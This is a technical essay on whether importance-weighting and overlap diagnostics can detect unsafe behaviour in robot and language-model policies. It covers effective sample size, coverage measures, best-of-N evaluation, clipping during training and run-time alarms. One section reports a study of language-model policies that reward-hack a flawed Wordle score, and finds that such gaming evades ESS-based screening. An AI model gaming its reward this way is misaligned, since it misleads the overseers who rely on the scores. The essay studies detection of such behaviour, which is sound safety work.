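*SafeMIL* (2025) points out that ordinary offline imitation implicitly assumes that demonstrations are safe. DexDICE explicitly assumes this of every pair in the safe support. The benchmark didn't meet this standard, because it counted a run as safe if the total cost was below the limit, even if some steps had a cost. Real demonstrations without an accident can also include risky steps. An action that causes harm once in a hundred attempts will look harmless in most sets of ten recordings.

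Safe steps can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose the robot's motor heats up in the narrow passage. The careful demonstrator spent 10% of the time there and the motor stayed cool, but under the support constraint the robot spends 67% there. If the state includes the motor's temperature, the constraint can exclude states where the motor is overheated. If it doesn't, the constraint permits every step even if the motor overheats. A penalty on frequencies gives some protection against hazards that build up this way.

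An action that is safe for the demonstrator can be dangerous for the learner. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that two robots of the same make can respond differently because of mechanical faults, low batteries, heavier loads or surface friction. A turn that is safe for an empty robot may tip a loaded one over.

### Does undemonstrated mean unsafe?

Much undemonstrated behaviour is harmless. Depending on the task, between 19% and 87% of the unlabelled runs in DexDICE's benchmark stayed within its cost limits. On a simulated runner, 38% of the trained policy's steps fell outside the estimated safe support, but its average cost was only 26% of the limit. The action filter reduced that share of steps to 0.07% but lowered the average cost only to 25% of the limit.

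Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe usually reduces performance, which may be acceptable near a serious hazard. But it can also cause harm. If no demonstrator needed the emergency stop, pressing it lies outside the safe support, so a filter would steer the robot towards a more familiar action even when stopping is safest.

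## Which overlap diagnostics work on language models and robots?

How useful these checks are depends on how well developers know the weights, which varies with the kind of policy. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to produce a given response. But a response of several hundred tokens is one long action, and its weight is a product of several hundred ratios, so it has the exponential growth in variance described earlier. A robot's developers can avoid that product by using the stationary ratio d_L/d_D, but they then have to estimate its state part. Human demonstrators also leave no record of their action probabilities.

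Some robot policies have no usable density. A diffusion policy produces actions easily, but calculating the probability of a given action is often impractical. A deterministic controller puts all its probability on one action, which is almost never exactly the one a person recorded. Developers of such policies have to compare samples of behaviour or run the policy.

### Small errors in token probabilities

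Even a language model's probabilities contain small errors, because different software and hardware compute slightly different values for the same text. Chen and colleagues note that errors in the log ratio add up from step to step. Suppose each token's log ratio has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 5% of the ratio. Over 500 tokens, the error in the log weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √500, or about 1.12.

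Two identical models should give every response a weight of 1 and an ESS of 100%. With these errors, the ESS falls to e^(−1.25), or 29%, and the mean weight rises to e^(0.625), or about 1.9. Errors of this size would hide a shortfall like the one in the earlier robot example, where a mean weight of 0.98 instead of 1 was the only sign that the robot visited places missing from the data.

### Five models and 4,961 prompts

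In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested reweighting on open-ended text. They logged the responses of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They used this log to estimate the average quality of four other configurations. GPT-5 scored every response, and they treated its scores as the true quality.

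The raw weights were extremely uneven, so Landesberg and Narayan also tried stabilising them. Their method orders the responses by the scores that a smaller language model gives them as a judge, and fits weights that only rise or only fall with that score. It then blends the fitted versions to reduce variance.

| Configuration | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights | Share of logged responses typical of it |
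|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

Ranking pairs of configurations by raw weights gave the right order only 38% of the time, and using stabilised weights gave it 47% of the time, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Generating fresh responses from each configuration and scoring them gave the right order 94% of the time.

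The high ESS after stabilisation is partly a result of the procedure itself. Averaging neighbouring weights can't lower the ESS if their mean stays the same. An optional last step, at its default setting, also limits the variance of the weights to 1. Since ESS is n/(1 + CV²), this step alone keeps the ESS at 50% or more of n, however different the models are. A high ESS is evidence of overlap only if nobody has altered the weights to raise it.

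The first row also shows how fragile the raw weights are. The model was the same, so its ESS should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Errors of about 5% per token over 500 tokens would be enough to cause that drop. The tail index also raised a false alarm. It was about 0.93 in the form used earlier, where values above 0.7 call for a warning.

Landesberg and Narayan maintain the software library they tested, and its recommended method came out best. That method scores fresh responses with the cheap judge, then corrects the judge using GPT-5 scores for part of the sample. However, scoring fresh responses without the correction already ranked 91% of pairs correctly, so most of the advantage over reweighting came from running the models. The correction mattered more for the confidence intervals. The 95% intervals contained the true quality in none of 50 repetitions without it and about 95% of the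 time with it.

Fresh responses remove the need for overlap between models, but the correction still relies on overlap between those responses and the ones used to fit it. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the correction to responses from the logging model and tested it on each of the other models. The corrected score for the unhelpful model was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, because its responses were unlike those used in the fit. They recommend checking 50 to 200 responses per model against the expensive score. That is enough to find a large average error, but if one response in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful responses.

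### A floor on precision

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of reweighting with a lower limit on its standard error. Let R be a region that contains most of the new model's responses, such as those in its usual style. The weights in R have to add up to the new model's share:

Σ d_D w = d_L(R), summed over R.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared weights then satisfy

Σ d_D w² ≥ d_L(R)²/d_D(R), summed over R.

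The two sides are equal if every weight in R is the same. Otherwise the left side is larger by a factor of 1 + χ²_R, where χ²_R is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions within R. Let σ² be the smallest variance that the outcome has for any fixed prompt and response in R. An outcome with weight w contributes at least w²σ² to the variance, so for n logged responses

standard error ≥ σ × d_L(R)/√(n × d_D(R)) × √(1 + χ²_R).

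With 500 demonstration steps, the limit for the robot's edge is 0.028σ. If half of all edge steps cause harm at random, σ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.014, which is more than the true harm rate of 0.01. If every edge step causes harm, σ and the limit are both zero, although the actual standard deviation is 0.028. The formula omits the variation in how many edge steps the log contains, which matters most when harm is certain to follow an edge step.

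The proof also uses the true weights, so it doesn't strictly apply to stabilised ones. Setting every weight to 1 would give an ESS of 100% and a small standard error, but it would estimate the logging model's quality no matter which model was being evaluated. Stabilisation probably moved the estimates toward that value. The stabilised estimates had a typical error of 0.025, about the same as for fresh responses (0.026), but they could hardly rank the models. The error figures exclude the unhelpful model, and the others all scored around 0.75, so any estimate near the logging model's average had a small error.

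### Measuring coverage of typical responses

The last column of the table estimates d_D(R), the share of logged responses that fall in R. To define R, Landesberg and Narayan calculate each response's average of −log p per token, where p is the token's probability under the new model. Low values mean that the text is ordinary for that model. R contains the responses below a cutoff, which they set so that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below it. They advise against relying on logs when d_D(R) is under 70%, and only the identical model reached that level.

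That threshold depends on the purpose and the amount of data. Landesberg and Narayan chose it for detecting quality differences of about 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts.

Low coverage explains only part of the failure. Landesberg and Narayan report that standard errors for the three models that really differed were inflated by factors of 24 to 61. The model with different instructions had the largest factor, even though it had the best coverage of the three. In the formula, coverage of 49% contributes a factor of only 0.9/√0.49, or about 1.3. The rest must come from uneven weights within R, which depend on the same error-prone probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of poor overlap and bad probabilities.

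A simulation with exact weights gives better evidence that limited overlap alone can cause the failure. Coverage was above 80% for texts of 25 tokens. For moderate and large differences between the models, coverage fell below 1% at 400 tokens, while the typical error of reweighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error from fresh responses stayed near 0.01 at every length.

The measure is unsuitable for rare harms because it leaves out the most unusual tenth of the new model's behaviour. In the robot example, the open path and the passage together account for 98% of the learned policy's time, so they would make up R. The demonstrator spends 99.9% of the time there, or 100% in the version that never visits the edge, so the robot would pass easily in both cases.

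### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to calculate its weights without any token probabilities. Suppose a logged response scores higher than a fraction F of the model's responses to the same prompt, and ties and duplicates are rare. It wins only if the N − 1 other draws all score lower, so its weight relative to the original model is

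w = N × F^(N−1).

Developers can estimate F by drawing more responses and counting how many score lower. This works even for a model they can reach only through a paid interface.

The formula also predicts the ESS. F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the mean squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), and the ESS is about 2/N of the sample. With N = 256 and the 3,973 logged prompts that Schweisthal and colleagues used, the predicted ESS is 31. They estimated F from 511 other stored responses per prompt, which makes the weights somewhat more uneven and lowers the prediction to about 23. They report an ESS of about 25. About half of the total weight falls on the eight or so prompts whose logged response was the best of its 512.

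The ESS is low here because the log is too small for such a selective policy, which is a different cause from the one in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Support is never missing, because best-of-N caps every weight at N, here 256, as it does when used to approximate a quantilizer.

Schweisthal and colleagues estimated how often best-of-N solved school mathematics problems, using three models and two reward models. At N = 256, the 95% intervals from reweighting alone contained the true accuracy in 92% to 95% of repetitions, but they were 0.63 to 0.74 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which made them nearly useless. Doubly robust intervals were only 0.13 to 0.36 wide, but they contained the true accuracy in just 75% to 90% of repetitions. Both methods used the same weights and therefore had the same ESS, so ESS couldn't show that the doubly robust intervals were overconfident.

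A larger N can exploit errors in the reward model. For one combination, every N above 1 lowered accuracy. Picking the N with the highest doubly robust estimate chose a harmful value in 73% of 100 repetitions. A more cautious rule raised N only when a lower confidence limit on the improvement was positive. It still chose a harmful value in 14% of repetitions, although its large-sample guarantee allows only 5%.

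### What next-token training covers

Best-of-N can only succeed if the model produces good responses often enough to find one among N draws. Ordinary next-token training helps here because, apart from a constant, it minimises KL(d_D ‖ d_L) over whole responses. Consider the demonstrator's responses that the model produces at least K times less often than the demonstrator does. Their share of the demonstrator's behaviour is at most

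(KL(d_D ‖ d_L) + 1/e)/log K.

The KL divergence is an average of log(d_D/d_L), so limiting it restricts how often that logarithm can be large. The 1/e term accounts for responses where the logarithm is negative. With a divergence of 1 nat per response and K = 1,000, the share is at most 20%, so at least 80% of the demonstrator's behaviour is at most 1,000 times rarer in the model's output.

Safety depends on what the model does that the demonstrator never would, and this divergence is a poor measure of that. By the limit derived earlier, a model 1 nat from the demonstrator could give responses outside the demonstrator's support up to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of the time. A low training loss can therefore be weak evidence of safety even when it is good evidence of capability.

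### Does a low ESS indicate harm?

If a fall in ESS signalled harmful behaviour, developers could use old logs to screen new models. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study published online in 2026, tested whether it does, using a language model of 0.5 billion parameters that plays the word game Wordle. The game allowed only 156 words, so the author could calculate every action probability exactly. The log contained 2,000 games in which the logging policy chose a random word 15% of the time, so every allowed word had some probability.

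The harmful policies were reward hackers. They scored better on a flawed measure, which gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place, and worse on a true measure, which rewarded solving the puzzle quickly. The author estimated each policy's flawed score from the log and then ran the policy to find the actual score.

| Policy | ESS, share of log | Choices rare in the log | Estimated score | Actual score |
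|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | 64% | 5% | 0.40–0.41 | 0.39–0.40 |
| Trained on the flawed score, not hacking | 48% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Worse on both scores | 12% | 12% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Better on both scores | 3% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mild hacker | 0% | 16% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hacker that solves more puzzles | 0% | 15% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Severe hacker | 0% | 15% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All three hackers had an ESS that rounded to 0%, meaning fewer than ten of the 2,000 games. But the best policy had an ESS of only 3%, below the 5% minimum set in advance for trusting an estimate. The policy that had become worse on both scores passed with 12%. A low ESS showed that a policy had changed a lot, whether for better or worse.

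The author then compared one hacker with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. ESS separated the two perfectly across 20 parts of the log. The author also tested whether each of six diagnostics tracked the estimated gap between the flawed and true scores clearly more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights. None did, though ESS came closest. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the estimated gap relied on the same unreliable weights.

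A signal that looked more promising was how often a policy chose words that the logging policy would almost never choose except at random. This share was at most 5% for harmless policies and at least 12% for harmful ones. An eighth policy weakens the pattern. It first appeared to be a hacker, but repeated training runs showed almost no effect on the true score, even though 12% of its choices were rare in the log. An unusual action may be a good reason for a closer look, but this check would miss a hacker that uses only ordinary words.

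The study used one flawed score, and one random seed for its off-policy evaluations. Its hacking models learned from a scripted teacher, after seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed. The study is a clear counterexample to using ESS as a harm detector, but it doesn't estimate how often ESS would fail this way in larger models.

### Evaluating a few choices instead of whole texts

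Overlap is much better when developers evaluate a small set of decisions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a health coach built on a language model. They left the text generator unchanged and compared policies for two decisions on each turn: which of three tools to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. These decisions have eight possible combinations.

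Capping the weights at 50 affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one of the 350 logged turns. A policy that always used a tool had the highest average value, but for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it did worse than never using tools on both task success and satisfaction. With only seven users in total, this result is an illustration rather than evidence about such people.

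The analysis treated each turn separately, which avoids the product over a conversation but ignores how one answer affects the next. It also can't detect harmful wording, because two detailed answers based on a web search count as the same action even if one contains dangerous advice. Defining actions this broadly gives good overlap by leaving out most of the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for deciding when to use a tool, but not for showing that the answers are safe.

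### Clipping and ESS during training

Reinforcement learning for language models also uses ratios, but they compare two recent versions of the same model, neither of which is the demonstrator. The model that generates the training text is often a few updates older than the model being trained, so training weights each response by the ratio between the two.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, applies a limit to each token. Let r be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and let g measure how much better than expected the result was. PPO maximises the average of

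min(r × g, clip(r) × g),

where clip(r) keeps r within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with a good result has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still earns nothing. This removes the incentive to go further, but other parts of the update can still push r out of the range.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives that work on whole responses. Truncated importance sampling caps the product of the token ratios, much like the clipping discussed earlier. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios and clips the result. Other methods discard responses with extreme ratios, which amounts to trimming.

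Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and each is 2% more likely under the current model than under the model that generated it. The full weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. Truncation caps it at 8, GSPO uses 1.02, and PPO's limit affects none of the tokens. All three methods keep one response from dominating an update, but they also make it hard to see that the current model is about 20,000 times more likely to write that response.

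Huang and colleagues found that a falling ESS is an early sign of failed training. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using text generated by a version of the model up to ten updates old and truncating importance weights at 8. The ESS fell first, then the divergence between that version and the current one rose sharply and accuracy dropped abruptly. Truncating at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other forms of clipping and discarding they tried, but didn't prevent it.

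Their method makes updates smaller when the ESS is low:

step size = usual step size × √(ESS now/ESS with fresh text).

The step size scales with the square root of the ESS, so if the ESS falls from 90% of the batch to 10%, the step shrinks to a third. This scaling comes from a rule of thumb for adjusting the step size to the number of examples in a batch. Combined with a method that reduces the variance of each update, it kept training stable with text up to 128 updates old. On a task that required using tools, the combination matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

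ESS works well for this purpose because training needs a warning when the current batch is unreliable, and ESS can be calculated from that batch. It doesn't measure how the finished model behaves. Each comparison is with a recent version of the model, so ESS could be near 100% for each of a thousand updates while the model moves far from the people it first imitated. A stable training run can also steadily increase a harmful behaviour if the reward favours it.

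### Detecting unfamiliar states on a robot

A robot can check its surroundings as it works and stop or ask for help when they look unfamiliar. The check needs a score for unfamiliarity, such as the distance to the nearest demonstration or the output of a classifier, and a threshold for when to act. It doesn't need the policy's density, so it also works for diffusion policies and deterministic controllers.

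Developers can control false alarms with demonstrations alone. Suppose they record 50 extra demonstration runs and set the alarm threshold at the highest score in any of them. Another run by the demonstrator under the same conditions then has at most a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of triggering the alarm, whatever the score measures. The learned policy moves differently, so its harmless runs may trigger the alarm more often.

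Developers can't use demonstrations to establish an upper limit on the share of dangerous episodes the alarm misses. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%, they would need about 300 dangerous episodes with no misses, and careful demonstrators don't provide those episodes.

Rare hazards also make most alarms false. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of edge steps and goes off falsely on 1% of other steps. If the robot spends 200 of 10,000 steps at the edge, the alarm detects 190 of them and gives 98 false alarms. If a better policy reaches the edge only once in 10,000 steps, there are about 100 false alarms for each real one. The robot's supervisors may start to ignore the alarms.

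Those error rates are optimistic compared with the performance of DexDICE's classifier, which ranked a safe state-action pair above an unsafe one with a probability of 0.64 to 0.95, depending on the task. If the scores of safe and unsafe pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of safe pairs would catch 50% of unsafe pairs on the best task and about 3% on the worst. An alarm with these error rates couldn't be the main protection against a fatal mistake.

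A combination can also be unfamiliar when each part of it is familiar. In the moving-target tests by Park and colleagues, the robot's position and the target's new position were each familiar, so checking either one alone would have revealed no problem. On one task, the area of target positions to which the planned grip responded shrank to 1.5% of its original size after 48 actions.

Refreshing the plan every 8 actions instead of every 24 raised one policy's success with moving targets only from 10% to 13% on one simulated task and from 33% to 39% on another. The policy had a recent picture of the target, but its later positions were tied to the original plan.

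Measuring how far the planned grasp shifts when the target moves, as Park and colleagues did, could itself serve as a diagnostic. If the target moves 5 cm and the planned grasp hardly moves, the policy is ignoring the change. The test requires no density estimate or examples of failure, only a way to alter the observation realistically. However, it covers only the changes that developers think to test, and a policy that responds correctly to the target can still head for an obstacle.

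### Which checks carry over

Generating text that nobody acts on is safe and costs little, so for many language-model evaluations developers can skip reweighting and test fresh responses. They need a large sample, because even 5,000 harmless responses are compatible with a harm rate of about 6 in 10,000. Running a model that sends emails or changes files can cause the harm under study, just as running a robot can. For these models, developers need a simulator or an isolated environment that reproduces the dangerous situations.

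| Diagnostic | Needs | Detects | Misses | Language models | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS and the largest weight's share | Unaltered weights, in any scale | A few samples dominating the estimate | Behaviour absent from the log; whether a change is harmful | Useful for small sets of choices, best-of-N and training batches; unreliable for long responses | Only with estimated weights |
| Tail index | Weights that include moderately large ones | Weights whose tail grows gradually | A sudden jump, as at the edge | Can raise a false alarm for two identical models | Only with estimated weights |
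| Mean weight | Exact weights in the right scale | Behaviour outside the data's support | Whether that behaviour is harmful | Works for short outputs; small token errors spoil it for long ones | Rarely possible with human demonstrators |
| Coverage of typical responses | Probabilities and samples from the new policy | A mismatch in ordinary behaviour | Harms in the most unusual tenth | Works if token probabilities are available | Needs a density; passes the example robot |
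| Ratio limits in training | Probabilities under two recent versions | Updates that are too large or noisy | Gradual drift away from the demonstrator | Stabilises training only | The same, for policies with a density |
| Classifier between two sources | Samples from both policies | A general difference in behaviour | Rare regions; may pick up harmless differences | Works without token probabilities | Works without a density |
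| Moving the target in the observation | A realistic way to edit the scene | A policy that ignores the change | Changes that nobody tests | Edited prompts could play the same role | Works without a density |
| Run-time alarm | Demonstrations and an unfamiliarity score | Unfamiliar states as they occur | Dangers that look familiar; the miss rate is usually unknown | Possible, with the same unknown miss rate | Works without a density, if the robot can still stop |
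| Fresh runs | A safe place to run the policy | Any harm that is frequent enough and recognised | Harms rarer than about 3 in n runs; conditions not tested | Cheap for text, harder for models that take actions | Slow or dangerous without a good simulator |
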